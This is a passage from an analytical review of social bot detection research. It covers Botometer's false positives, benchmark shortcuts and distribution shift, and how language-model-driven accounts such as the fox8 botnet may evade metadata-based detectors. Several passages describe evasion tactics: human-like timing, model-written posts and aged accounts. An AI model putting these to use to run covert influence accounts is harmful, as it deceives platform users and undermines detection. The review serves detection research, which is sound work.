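The average poorly predicts how well the classifier will detect any particular botnet. The classifier caught nearly all the bursty bots without having been trained on any, but almost none of the app advertisers. An investigator would not know in advance which of these cases a new operation resembled.

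The average recall of 55% is better than Echeverría and colleagues suggest when they call it "almost as bad as random". That recall would be no better than chance if the classifier also flagged 55% of humans, but in the ordinary test it flagged only about 1% of them. If the classifiers in the leave-one-out test flagged a similarly small share of humans, they performed well above chance on average, though they still missed nearly half the bots.

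Some of the bots counted as unseen had probably appeared in the training data. The collection includes a class of 721 fake followers and three classes sorted by vendor, with 33, 64 and 624 accounts. Those three classes also total 721, and Cresci and colleagues had built their fake-follower dataset by merging purchases from the same three vendors. When the researchers left out one of these classes, copies of many of its accounts apparently stayed in the training data. That would help explain recall of 87% and 89% on the two fake-follower classes in the balanced test.

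The last two columns of the table are more encouraging. Retrained with 32 examples, the classifier detected nearly all the app advertisers, presumably because those accounts closely resembled one another. Even 256 examples barely helped it detect the honeypot bots, which came from many operators. Quick retraining therefore works best against an operator who runs many similar accounts, and it requires someone to find the first few by other means. An operator could make those first examples less useful by giving each account its own habits.

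Botometer seems to have improved in the same way. It detected 21% of the political retweeters in the test by Cresci and colleagues, but when Echeverría and colleagues later checked the surviving accounts, 92% scored above 0.5. This is probably because Botometer's developers had added these bots to its training data. Yang and colleagues list Cresci's dataset among those used to train the tool. Botometer still scored fewer than 3% of the bursty bots above 0.5, and only 21% of the bots with about 1,000 followers that Gilani and colleagues' students had labelled.

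### What the classifiers had learned

These failures could simply be due to the variety of bots. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, argue that the datasets are also part of the cause. They trained very small decision trees on each of the benchmarks, the shared datasets that researchers use to compare classifiers. Each tree applied at most four tests in a row to an account.

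On most benchmarks, the small trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy. On the benchmark that includes the Rome retweeters, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy.

The human accounts in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which used an automated account to ask people who mentioned earthquakes for details. The researchers counted those who answered as confirmed humans. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly by recognising participants in the earthquake project, but this is useless on other accounts, because most people on Twitter have no reason to mention earthquakes.

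Hays and colleagues found similar shortcuts in metadata:

- **Creation date.** In a dataset of spammers caught by honeypots over about eight months from December 2009, a small tree that relied heavily on the date an account was created reached 91% accuracy. Spam accounts tend not to last long, so most of those caught were new. The date partly records when the researchers set their trap.
- **Verified mark.** In TwiBot-20, a benchmark from 2020, one question about whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. The creators of the dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

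A simple rule could be a good one if bots are easy to recognise, but then a rule learned from one dataset should also work on others. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a random forest on each dataset and running it on the rest. They used only four metadata counts: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and appearances on other users' lists. Most results on the other datasets were close to chance.

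Some results were well below chance, which means that traits that marked bots in the training data marked humans in the test data. If the bots in one dataset post constantly and those in another hardly post at all, a classifier trained on the first will tend to mistake the second dataset's humans for bots. Yang and colleagues found such reversals in 2019 with 20 features, so they do not come only from using too few features.

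Training on more datasets did not solve the problem. Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets at a time and tested them on the tenth. When they held out the dataset from Gilani and colleagues, balanced accuracy was 0.78 on accounts from the other nine datasets and 0.52 on the held-out one, barely above chance. It fell from 0.76 to 0.53 when they held out a dataset of Italian retweeters, and from 0.78 to 0.55 when they held out TwiBot-20.

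Balanced accuracy stayed relatively high on three datasets, at 0.84 and 0.83 on two from Cresci's group and 0.77 on accounts from the 2018 American midterm elections. Hays and colleagues attribute such exceptions to shared accounts or similar methods of collection. That explanation fits the two Cresci datasets, which contain the same fake followers, but it fits the midterm data less well because a different group collected those accounts. The political bots in the midterm data may actually resemble bots elsewhere.

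Another experiment tested whether each dataset at least represents one kind of bot, such as spammers. If it did, spammers from different datasets should be hard to tell apart. A small decision tree identified which of seven datasets a spammer came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. For example, the retweeters from Rome were identifiable because they tweeted in Italian. The human accounts could also be told apart by dataset, though less reliably.

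This evidence cannot fully separate the effects of collection methods from real variety among bots. The Rome botnet, for example, tweeted in Italian, and that was not an artifact of how researchers sampled it. Either way, the classifier learns what distinguishes one set of bots from one set of humans, so high accuracy on that dataset is weak evidence that it has learned anything about automation in general.

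### Choosing better training data

The best counterargument to these results is that researchers can choose their training data more carefully. Yang and colleagues tried this with the metadata-only approach behind BotometerLite. They took eight labelled datasets and trained a random forest on each of the 247 combinations that included both bots and humans. They then ranked the classifiers on six tests: cross-validation, performance on four other datasets, and agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. They chose the classifier with the best combined ranking.

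It had trained on only five of the eight datasets. The table gives the AUC on the four datasets outside the training data:

| Test accounts | Botometer | Metadata only, all eight datasets | Metadata only, five selected datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2018 midterm election accounts | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Accounts from Gilani and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
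| Italian retweeters | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Training on less data worked better in all four cases. If the labels in different datasets contradict one another, adding a dataset can teach the classifier a pattern that is wrong elsewhere. In the midterm test, a classifier using 20 facts from an account's profile slightly outperformed Botometer, which uses 1,000 features.

But the large gains came on the two easier datasets. Hays and colleagues later separated the midterm bots from the humans with 97% accuracy using a single question. On the two harder datasets, selection raised the AUC by only 0.03 or 0.04. Classifiers trained and tested within each of those datasets reached AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87, so the metadata did contain useful information, but the patterns that worked there differed from those in the selected training data.

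The follower ratio, the number of followers per account followed, is a likely example. The winning classifier treated a high ratio as a sign of a human, but in the data from Gilani and colleagues it was a sign of a bot. A classifier can't use both rules unless it can identify which kind of account it is classifying.

The reported scores are probably also a little too high. Yang and colleagues used the four outside datasets to choose the best of 247 candidates, so those datasets were not a completely independent test. Even then, the classifier needed a lower threshold for unfamiliar accounts. The best threshold was 0.48 in cross-validation, with 93% recall, and 0.32 on the outside datasets, with 68% recall. An investigator with no labelled accounts from a new operation would not know how far to lower the threshold.

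Botometer's fourth version has separate classifiers for different kinds of bot and takes the highest of their scores. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) reports that this method improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 56% on unseen accounts. The improvement is relative, so a score of 0.40 would become about 0.62. The method should help most when a new botnet resembles a familiar type. But spammers from different datasets are easy to tell apart, which suggests that new botnets will not always resemble familiar ones.

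Later work has not settled whether detectors can catch bots they were not trained on. *BotSSCL* (2024) introduced a detector that learns partly without labels, and reports that the detector generalised in leave-one-botnet-out tests on two datasets. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) still treats detection beyond the training datasets as an open challenge. It adds that language models have made bots better at imitating human behaviour as well as human language.

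### Bots that change over time

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) points out that a published result normally covers certain bots at a certain time, and that the classifier's performance on other kinds of bots or at later dates is unknown. Leave-one-botnet-out tests mostly measure performance on other kinds of bots. To study performance at later dates, researchers have to follow accounts over several years.

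Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections*, followed almost 245,000 accounts that discussed American politics on Twitter during the 2016 presidential election and the 2018 midterms. They identified about 31,000 as bots. By 2018 these bots had changed how much they posted and when, and their activity looked more human.

In 2016, the distribution of time gaps between an account's consecutive tweets, one of the measures used, was clearly different for bots and humans. By 2018, Ferrara reports in his overview of this research, statistical tests no longer separated the two. A classifier that had learned the 2016 pattern would have lost one of its signals within two years, before operators had modern language models.

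Luceri and colleagues interpret the change as an attempt to avoid detection, but they could not observe the operators' intentions. The change could also have come from new scheduling software, for example, or from owners who began to run some accounts by hand. The sample contains only accounts that lasted from one election to the next. Bots that Twitter removed after 2016 are missing, so those that remained may have been unusually hard to detect from the start.

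Some signs that an account is a bot did not fade. *Down the bot hole* (2020), which covers the year before the 2018 midterms, finds that bots' activity rose and fell over the year much as humans' did. But the average bot still posted about three times as many tweets as the average human, and retweets made up 81% of bots' activity and 74% of humans'. An operator can make an account active at plausible times and still leave it posting far more than most people do.

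More detailed timing measures also separated the groups. *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics* (2018) studied tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. Pozzana and Ferrara used Botometer to label about 19,000 accounts as bots and 290,000 as humans, then divided each account's tweets into sessions, starting a new session after any break of an hour or more.

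Over sessions of 20 to 25 tweets, humans gradually retweeted and replied more and wrote shorter posts, perhaps because they were getting tired. Bots showed no such trend. They also more often left round intervals between tweets, such as exactly 10 or 30 minutes. Botometer does not use sessions, so its labels did not directly create the difference.

Pozzana and Ferrara then built a classifier from session data and simple facts about each tweet, and it reached an average AUC of 0.81 to 0.86 in cross-validation. They trained and tested it on the campaign bots that Cresci and colleagues had collected, so the result does not show whether the method would catch a new botnet. A language model that writes each post separately does not tire, so its accounts might show the same flat pattern. An operator who knew about the pattern could set the software to shorten its posts as a session went on.

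## Audits of false alarms and misses in political research

Most tests on unfamiliar bots measured how many bots a classifier missed, but studies of political debates also risk counting people as bots. Several teams have audited these studies, either by running Botometer on accounts whose owners they knew or by examining accounts that earlier studies had counted as bots. They found many false alarms, partly because the tool has weaknesses and partly because bots are usually a minority of accounts.

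### False alarms when bots are rare

Suppose a researcher runs a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 bots and 495 of the 9,900 humans (5%). Precision is 80 / (80 + 495), or about 14%, so roughly six of every seven flagged accounts belong to people.

The researcher would also conclude that 5.75% of the accounts were bots, almost six times the true share. The table shows how the same classifier performs at other base rates.

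| Real bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 500 | 400 | 475 | 8.8% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 1,200 | 425 | 16.3% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 20.0% | 80% |

Botometer's developers tried to account for the base rate. Version 3 introduced a second score, the "complete automation probability", which applies Bayes' theorem:

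P(bot | score) = P(score | bot) × P(bot) / P(score)

Here P(bot) is the assumed share of bots on Twitter, and P(score) is how common the score is among all accounts. Yang and colleagues set P(bot) at 0.15, the upper end of a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active accounts were bots. If a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 61% chance of being a bot when P(bot) is 0.15, but an 8% chance when it is 0.01.

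Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the 15% estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked its results by hand. They also argue that any study that counts bots with a threshold is circular, because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming a value for P(bot), the quantity the study is meant to measure. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the classifier's recall and false positive rate for the accounts they were studying, but they rarely know these rates.

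### Known politicians and known bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, scored 4,134 accounts with Botometer's third version every day from March to early June 2019. The known humans were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The known bots were 928 accounts, mostly from Botwiki (an online catalogue of creative bots), and 27 bots that tweeted in German. Botometer's developers had labelled the other 2,161 accounts by hand and used them to train the tool.

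Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots well, with an AUC of 0.93. For the German politicians the AUC was only about 0.77. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts to create populations in which 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used:

| Accounts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 59% | 20% |
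| German politicians and the 928 bots | 24% | 10% |

These figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.5% for the whole collection and 5.6% for the German politicians. Raising the threshold to protect people from false alarms left most of the bots undetected. Because humans also outnumbered bots by more than five to one, even these low rates could make people a sizable share of the accounts flagged as bots.

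The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the 928 bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. So did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Botometer relies on an account's latest tweets, so the score can change whenever the account posts. A study that scores each account only once may count a different set of bots than the same study would a week later.

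Rauchfleisch and Kaiser deliberately chose obvious cases, reasoning that a tool that fails on these will do worse on disguised accounts. This reasoning holds better for the politicians than for the bots. Many of the bots were labelled as automated in their profiles. A person would notice this immediately, but a classifier trained largely on spammers and fake followers might not recognise a novelty bot. The low recall is therefore weak evidence about how many covert political bots Botometer would miss.

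### Accounts that earlier studies had counted as bots

Gallwitz and Kreil also tested accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, at the usual threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress who were on Twitter. In May 2019 it flagged only 0.4% of them, possibly because the developers had since added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. False positive rates that month were still high for other groups, including 12% of Nobel laureates, 18% of Reuters journalists and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa. Their earlier article in Tagesspiegel Background, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, reports a rate of 12% for German members of parliament (60 of 515 accounts).

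To find out what share of the "bots" in a published study were human, someone has to check the flagged accounts, because lists of known people can't show this. Gallwitz and Kreil say most researchers they contacted were very reluctant to share these accounts, so they repeated one study and obtained the original list from another.

**Followers of German parties.** Keller and Klinger (2019) used Botometer to estimate that bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 52%. Upgrades to the tool may explain part of this jump, since Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable.

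Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them a sample of 109. They read the tweets and replies, looked for unusual timing and checked which programs had sent the posts. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account and got no answer. Many others had been inactive for months or years, and six had posted from game apps that reward players for tweeting their progress.

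Dunn and colleagues (2020) studied whether bots spread criticism of vaccines to American Twitter users. Botometer flagged 197,971 of the roughly 5.1 million accounts they scored, or 3.9%. Dunn's team shared the list, and Gallwitz and Kreil selected every 1,500th account, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed. Among the other 121, they found 116 humans with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician, a trauma surgeon and a former official of the World Health Organization.

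The remaining five used some automation, but for things like job advertisements and travel articles. If these five count as bots, precision was 4%. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots, it would have been only 12%. The false alarms do not undermine Dunn and colleagues' main conclusion that bots played a limited role.

Gallwitz and Kreil describe two other research groups that checked Botometer's results by hand. One group, studying the debate over masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, examined 500 random accounts and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. The researchers described many of the flagged users as simply very active. The other group, studying opinions about vaccines, found that only one of 68 flagged accounts was automated.

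These checks are good evidence that most accounts flagged in these debates belonged to people, but weaker evidence that no bots were present. Even if a random sample of 109 flagged accounts contained no bots, bots could still make up as much as 2.7% of all flagged accounts, or about 7,300 accounts, at the 95% confidence level. Gallwitz and Kreil did not check the accounts that Botometer had passed as human. Manual checks can also miss well-disguised bots, as the paid participants did in the test by Cresci and colleagues. Gallwitz and Kreil probably did better than those participants because they looked at posting software and timing as well as profiles, but they report no measure of how often independent judges agreed with them.

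### The Botometer team's replies

Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser responded by checking the 27 politicians' accounts that had scored above 0.76. Only one showed anything like automation. Its owner had linked it to Facebook, so her posts there also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others were inactive.

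The developers also trained Botometer's fourth version on the accounts that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had collected. This probably reduced errors on those accounts, but the accounts can no longer be used to test the tool independently. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that the new version performed better overall, though they thought it still had too little training data in languages other than English.

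In their tutorial on Botometer, Yang and colleagues accused some critics of "cherry-picking". They wrote that one could select small groups with high false positive rates and then argue that no detection tool works or that social bots do not exist. This objection is reasonable for lists of journalists or Nobel laureates, since a critic could leave out groups on which the tool did well. In the two audits of flagged accounts, Gallwitz and Kreil sampled at fixed intervals from the whole list, so the objection is weak there.

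Gallwitz and Kreil went further than their evidence when they wrote that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot". The marketing firm's automated accounts in Rome's 2014 mayoral election appear to be such an example.

The two sides also disagree about whether researchers can avoid the problem by comparing whole distributions of scores, as the developers recommend. Yang and colleagues show how thresholds can mislead, using 6,000 tweets about two cryptocurrencies and Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7 the result reversed, because many accounts tweeting about cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, while more of those tweeting about Apple scored near 1. Researchers can see this pattern in the distributions but not in a single percentage. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found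 that distributions also differed between groups made up entirely of humans, so a difference between two debates does not prove that one has more bots.

Both sides recommend hand-labelling a sample of accounts from the debate under study. In their later review, Yang and colleagues call this the best solution for accounts unlike those in the training data, but acknowledge that it is often impractical.

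### Disagreement between tools

A researcher could instead run several detectors and compare their results. Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three methods on five political debates. Hays and colleagues report that the methods differed significantly in which accounts they classified as bots.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that Echeverría and colleagues found very little overlap between the bots that Botometer and Tweetbotornot identified in political data. The survey also reproduces results in which Tweetbotornot detected 69% of accounts in the Rauchfleisch and Kaiser dataset, which has many self-declared bots, but 31% in a set of political bots and 4% or less in several other datasets.

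Some studies have reported better agreement. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) compares Botometer with Bot Sentinel, which looks for trolls and coordinated accounts as well as bots. Botometer classified 25.3% of the accounts as bots and Bot Sentinel 26.5%, which the researchers took as support for their estimate of the bot share.

The two tools could flag similar numbers of accounts without flagging the same ones. If their results were independent, only about 6.7% of the accounts (0.253 × 0.265) would be flagged by both. Bot Sentinel also looks for trolls and coordinated accounts, so unless nearly all of these were bots, it should have flagged more accounts than the other tool if both were accurate. A better check would count the accounts that both tools flagged and then examine a sample by hand.

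### Calling opponents bots

Human judgement is also biased in political research. In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!*, Wischnewski and colleagues (2021) asked people to distinguish human Twitter users from openly partisan bots that the researchers had created. The researchers expected people to suspect accounts with opposing political views more often, according to *You are a Bot!* (2023). Hays and colleagues cite this experiment and another study as evidence that human annotators have this bias.

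Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that people who know about social bots may use the term as an insult to discredit accounts they disagree with. If so, teaching annotators about bots won't necessarily make their labels more neutral. Botometer's developers have seen users cite its scores to justify calling opponents bots, which they describe as a misuse of the tool.

Biased labels could create a political difference where none exists. Suppose annotators from one party review 1,000 human accounts from each of two parties and wrongly label 5% of their own side and 15% of the other side as bots. The dataset then contains 50 "bots" from the annotators' party and 150 from the other. A classifier trained on it may learn habits that are common among the second party's supporters, such as frequent retweeting, and then label more of that party's supporters as bots wherever it is used.

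Some of Botometer's training data raises related concerns. One set of 62 political bots contains only accounts that amplified right-wing messages in the United States, though it is a tiny part of the data. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the training data also includes accounts labelled as bots because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. People do this by hand, so these accounts may have been labelled for their style of activism rather than for automation.

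Small differences between parties are therefore hard to interpret. Badawy and colleagues, for example, reported bot shares among liberal and conservative users that differed by only 1.3 percentage points. False positive rates differed by far more than that across the groups of known humans that Gallwitz and Kreil tested, so a gap this small could arise even if both sides used bots equally.

### Human-run troll accounts

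Even a perfect bot detector would miss deceptive accounts that people run by hand. A low bot score for an account run by Russia's Internet Research Agency may be correct about automation, but someone using the score to find influence operations would miss the account.

Research by Badawy and colleagues shows that a count of bots could miss much of a troll operation. Their data on the 2016 election included 221 of the troll accounts that Congress had identified. About 40,000 users retweeted these accounts a total of 83,719 times, and three trolls received 89% of the retweets. The researchers obtained Botometer scores for 34,160 of these users. Only 2,126, or 6%, scored above 0.5, so Botometer did not rate most of the users who spread the trolls' messages as likely bots.

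These scores are for the people and bots who retweeted the trolls. The trolls' own accounts could not be scored because Botometer needs recent tweets from a live account, and the accounts were no longer active when Congress published its list. In *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021) said they believed, but had not measured, that human trolls would also score as bots because their accounts would be new or behave suspiciously.

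If they are right, a high score can identify some covert accounts but is poor evidence that software runs them. Otherwise, a study that equates bots with manipulation leaves out much of the Russian operation. To find out, researchers would need to score accounts while they were active and later learn who ran them.

### "A fifth of the debate was bots"

The best-known claim about bot shares comes from Bessi and Ferrara's study of the 2016 American election. The Social Science Research Council summarises the study as finding that bots posted almost 4 million tweets, nearly 20% of those about the election. Boichak and colleagues cite the study for the claim that as much as a fifth of election traffic on Twitter was "orchestrated". This is a stronger claim, because software can post tweets without anyone organising a campaign. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) attributes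 some of the field's contradictions to bias in how researchers cite and discuss results.

The one-fifth figure is a share of tweets. Bessi and Ferrara estimated the share of accounts at 15%, extrapolating from the most active ones. Busy accounts also have more effect on a share of tweets. A person who posts 100 times and receives a high bot score adds as much to the total as 50 flagged accounts that post twice each. In the study of the mask debate, Botometer wrongly flagged some very active people.

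Nobody measured the classifier's false positive rate on these accounts, so the share of the 15% that were false alarms is unknown. If only 1% of the accounts were bots and the classifier caught 80% of those, a false positive rate of about 14% would produce the reported 15%. In other tests, BotOrNot's false positive rate ranged from 2% to 47%, depending on the accounts, so the 15% could include many real bots or hardly any.

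A similar figure for the 2018 midterms depended on the choice of threshold. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019) reports that 21.1% of users in its main dataset were bots, at a threshold of 0.3. The researchers said that Botometer's new version had rescaled its scores, so that 0.3 was about as sensitive as 0.5 had been, and that bots had become more sophisticated. Adjusting for the rescaling is sensible. But lowering the threshold because bots are expected to be harder to detect raises the bot count on the basis of that expectation, and it also flags more human users as bots.

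Published bot shares are also a poor way to track whether AI-driven accounts are escaping detection. In the example with 100 bots among 10,000 accounts, suppose language models helped the bots blend in and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.40. The classifier would flag 40 bots instead of 80 but still flag 495 humans, so the reported bot share would fall only from 5.75% to 5.35%.

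## Theory: what a fixed bot population means and what generative models change

Researchers measure a classifier's recall and false positive rate on labelled accounts. Those figures apply to new accounts only if the new bots and humans behave like the labelled ones. Any claim that methods from older metadata research will detect AI-driven accounts depends on this assumption.

### The fixed-population assumption

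Let x stand for everything a classifier records about an account, such as its age, posting rate and posting software. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an account with those features is a bot:

P(bot | x) = P(x | bot) × P(bot) / [P(x | bot) × P(bot) + P(x | human) × P(human)]

Here P(x | bot) is how common the features are among bots, P(x | human) is how common they are among humans, and P(bot) is the base rate. A random forest does not calculate these quantities separately. It learns which features go with which label, so its scores reflect the values that the three quantities had in the training data. The scores stay reliable only if all three are the same in use:

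- P(x | bot) in use = P(x | bot) in training
- P(x | human) in use = P(x | human) in training
- P(bot) in use = P(bot) in training

Recall depends only on P(x | bot), the false positive rate depends only on P(x | human), and precision depends on both of these and on the base rate of bots. The base rate in the training data rarely matches the rate where the detector is used, because researchers often train on similar numbers of bots and humans, but this mismatch is the easiest to correct. The core of the fixed-population assumption is that P(x | bot) is the same in both settings, and this is the equality that AI-driven accounts are most likely to break.

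Suppose 40% of bots and 8% of humans post through a scheduling program. In a dataset that is half bots, an account that uses the program has an 83% chance of being a bot. On a platform where 1% of accounts are bots, the chance is about 5%, which is lower but still above the 1% base rate. If bot operators then change their methods so that only 8% of bots use the program, the chance falls to 1%, and use of the program no longer helps identify bots.

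### Changes in number, behaviour and definition

If an election brought ten times as many bots, all running the same scripts as before, only P(bot) would change. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate the new share of each class from an existing classifier's output, without new labels, even if the classifier is biased. Their motivation comes from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. A flu outbreak, for example, makes flu more common without changing its symptoms.

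P(x | bot) changes when bots behave differently, but it can also change when no operator does anything differently, because the mix of bot types can shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of plankton, which biologists group into broad classes that each contain several species. If one species multiplies, its class looks different on average, although each species looks the same as before. "Bot" is also a broad class, which includes fake followers, news feeds, political retweeters and now AI-driven accounts. As AI-driven accounts become a larger part of it, a recall measured on the old mixture no longer applies. If researchers had enough labelled AI-driven accounts to treat them as a separate class, only the share of accounts in each class would change.

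The meaning of "bot" can change too, which González and colleagues call concept shift. For example, a campaign volunteer might copy replies from a chatbot and post them by hand. No software runs the account, so it is not a bot by the usual definitions. If a research group decides to count such accounts anyway, the share of bots it reports rises even though nobody has behaved differently. González and colleagues describe concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, and they know of no method for estimating shares that was designed to handle it. The classifier needs new labels that follow the new definition.

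Human behavior changes too. In 2017 Twitter raised the tweet limit from 140 to 280 characters, which let both bots and humans write longer posts. If AI writing aids lead ordinary people to post more often, P(x | human) will change, and a classifier that relies on posting rate will flag more of them as bots.

### Behaviour was cheap to automate before text was

Bots could have human-like metadata without language models. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?*, argued that it was easiest to automate a bot's behaviour and leave the writing to people. They estimated that a moderately experienced developer would need less than an hour to build a simple bot that answered tweets. They built a more convincing one in less than two days. It kept a daily rhythm with pauses that imitated sleep and work, limited how much it posted, and randomly varied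 its timing. It also followed other users to gain followers, and unfollowed those who did not follow back.

The team worked with a television station to run this program on 30 German-language Twitter accounts. People wrote all the content, because software that could generate creative posts for the campaign would have required far more effort than the rest of the system. Templates would have been easier but would have produced repetitive posts.

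BotOrNot gave 27 of the accounts scores between 0.37 and 0.60, with an average of 0.48, and eleven scored above 0.5. As a group they scored higher than ordinary accounts, but their separate scores for timing, friends and network did not differ significantly from those of a sample of German users. Among the metadata scores, the main difference was in the one that included account age, because the accounts were only days old.

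Language models remove the need for human writers, who were the expensive part of this design. An operator could keep the two-day program and use a model only to write the posts, without having it choose any of the actions. The resulting accounts would have original text and fairly human-like metadata.

### Seven premises behind the older signs

Research on older bots relied on several assumptions, most of them unstated. The table shows how well each one holds when a model only writes an account's posts and when it also chooses the account's actions.

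| Premise | Model only writes the posts | Model also chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original text is costly, so bots copy and link | fails | fails |
| Bots do not hold conversations | fails | fails |
| One program produces uniform behaviour | unaffected | may fail |
| Automation shows in the posting software | unaffected | unaffected |
| An account is either a bot or a human | was already false | becomes harder to apply |
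| Past botnets resemble future ones | can hold if scripts stay the same | becomes less likely |
| Operators do not adapt | was already false | adapting may become cheaper |

Gilani and colleagues believed that bots retweeted and linked because they could not easily create new material. Language models now let even students produce new text in bulk. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a competition in which 108 student teams used language models to run bots on a simulated social network. The bots published about 7 million posts in four weeks, or roughly 65,000 per team.

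Making text easier to generate does not necessarily make bots less conspicuous. The competition rewarded engagement, and most teams posted in high volume rather than trying subtler kinds of influence. An operator whose client pays for visible activity has a similar incentive. Copied text may therefore become a weaker sign of a bot while a high posting rate remains a useful one.

**Conversation.** The number of replies was never a dependable sign of a person, since most of the bot groups that Gilani and colleagues studied made more replies and mentions than humans did. Sustained exchanges were better evidence. A simple script can now produce such exchanges by passing each incoming message to a model and posting the answer. If the model also chooses the actions, it can ignore some messages and end a conversation at a plausible point. But neither arrangement guarantees that real people will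 reply, so the responses an account receives may still be informative.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites evidence that human behaviour is inherently more varied than automated behaviour. Using a generative model to write a scripted account's text does not change the script's timing or its mix of posts, replies and retweets. The fox8 botnet may be an example. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) suspect that a single probabilistic program set the accounts' activity while ChatGPT wrote the text.

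A model that chooses an account's actions could vary them with the account's persona and the posts it sees. The model could also make similar choices for every account, which would create a new kind of uniformity. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) expect AI-driven accounts to remain fairly regular. To measure this regularity, they turn each account's history into a string of letters that stand for original posts, retweets and replies. They then run the string through a standard file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive strings more than varied ones.

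Their detector was 98.46% and 97.50% accurate on two datasets of AI-driven bots. It also analysed the wording of posts, so we cannot tell from these figures how much regularity helped. The bots in one dataset, fox8, probably followed fixed rules, and the other dataset came from a simulation, so neither result is strong evidence about covert accounts whose actions a model chooses.

**Posting software.** The label Twitter attached to a post depended on how the post reached the platform, so using a model to write the text or choose the actions does not by itself change the label.

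Cyborgs, accounts run partly by a person and partly by software, had made the division between bots and humans unreliable before generative models. A person who asks a model to write a post and publishes it by hand leaves the metadata of a human account. If the person lets a model run the account overnight, the metadata reflects both human and automated activity, and neither label describes the account well.

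In the leave-one-botnet-out tests, average recall was only about 55%, so data from past botnets did not reliably identify new ones even before language models. Metadata from earlier botnets remains useful if an operator keeps an old script and changes only the text. But training data contains few accounts whose actions a language model chose, so researchers have little basis for predicting what their metadata looks like.

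Most machine-learning methods assume that patterns in the data don't change and that nobody is trying to fool the program. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, neither assumption holds on social media, where bot operators adapt. Bots were crude until about 2011. Later ones had more followers and repeated themselves less, and from 2016 many closely resembled people. A classifier designed for the better-connected bots of 2011–2013 did not work on those that appeared from 2016.

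*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contest is uneven. Attackers can easily vary their content and test what gets through, while defenders have to verify accounts and risk losing users' trust when they flag real people. A model that chooses actions could extend this trial and error from wording to timing and targets. But the operator still needs feedback. Anyone could once check an account with Botometer, as Grimme and colleagues did. Without a public detector, an operator may learn only that a platform has suspended some accounts, not why.

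Researchers can also try to anticipate new bots. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces artificial examples of bots while another learns to distinguish them from real accounts, and each improves in response to the other. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, presents this as a more proactive approach. But the artificial examples help only if they resemble the bots that operators later build, and *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* lists checking this among the open challenges.

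### What operators still have to obtain

A language model cannot change an account's creation date, so an operator who wants old accounts must wait, buy them or steal them. A recent creation date is therefore useful evidence, but a determined operator can avoid having one. Most of the fox8 accounts, for example, were more than seven years old.

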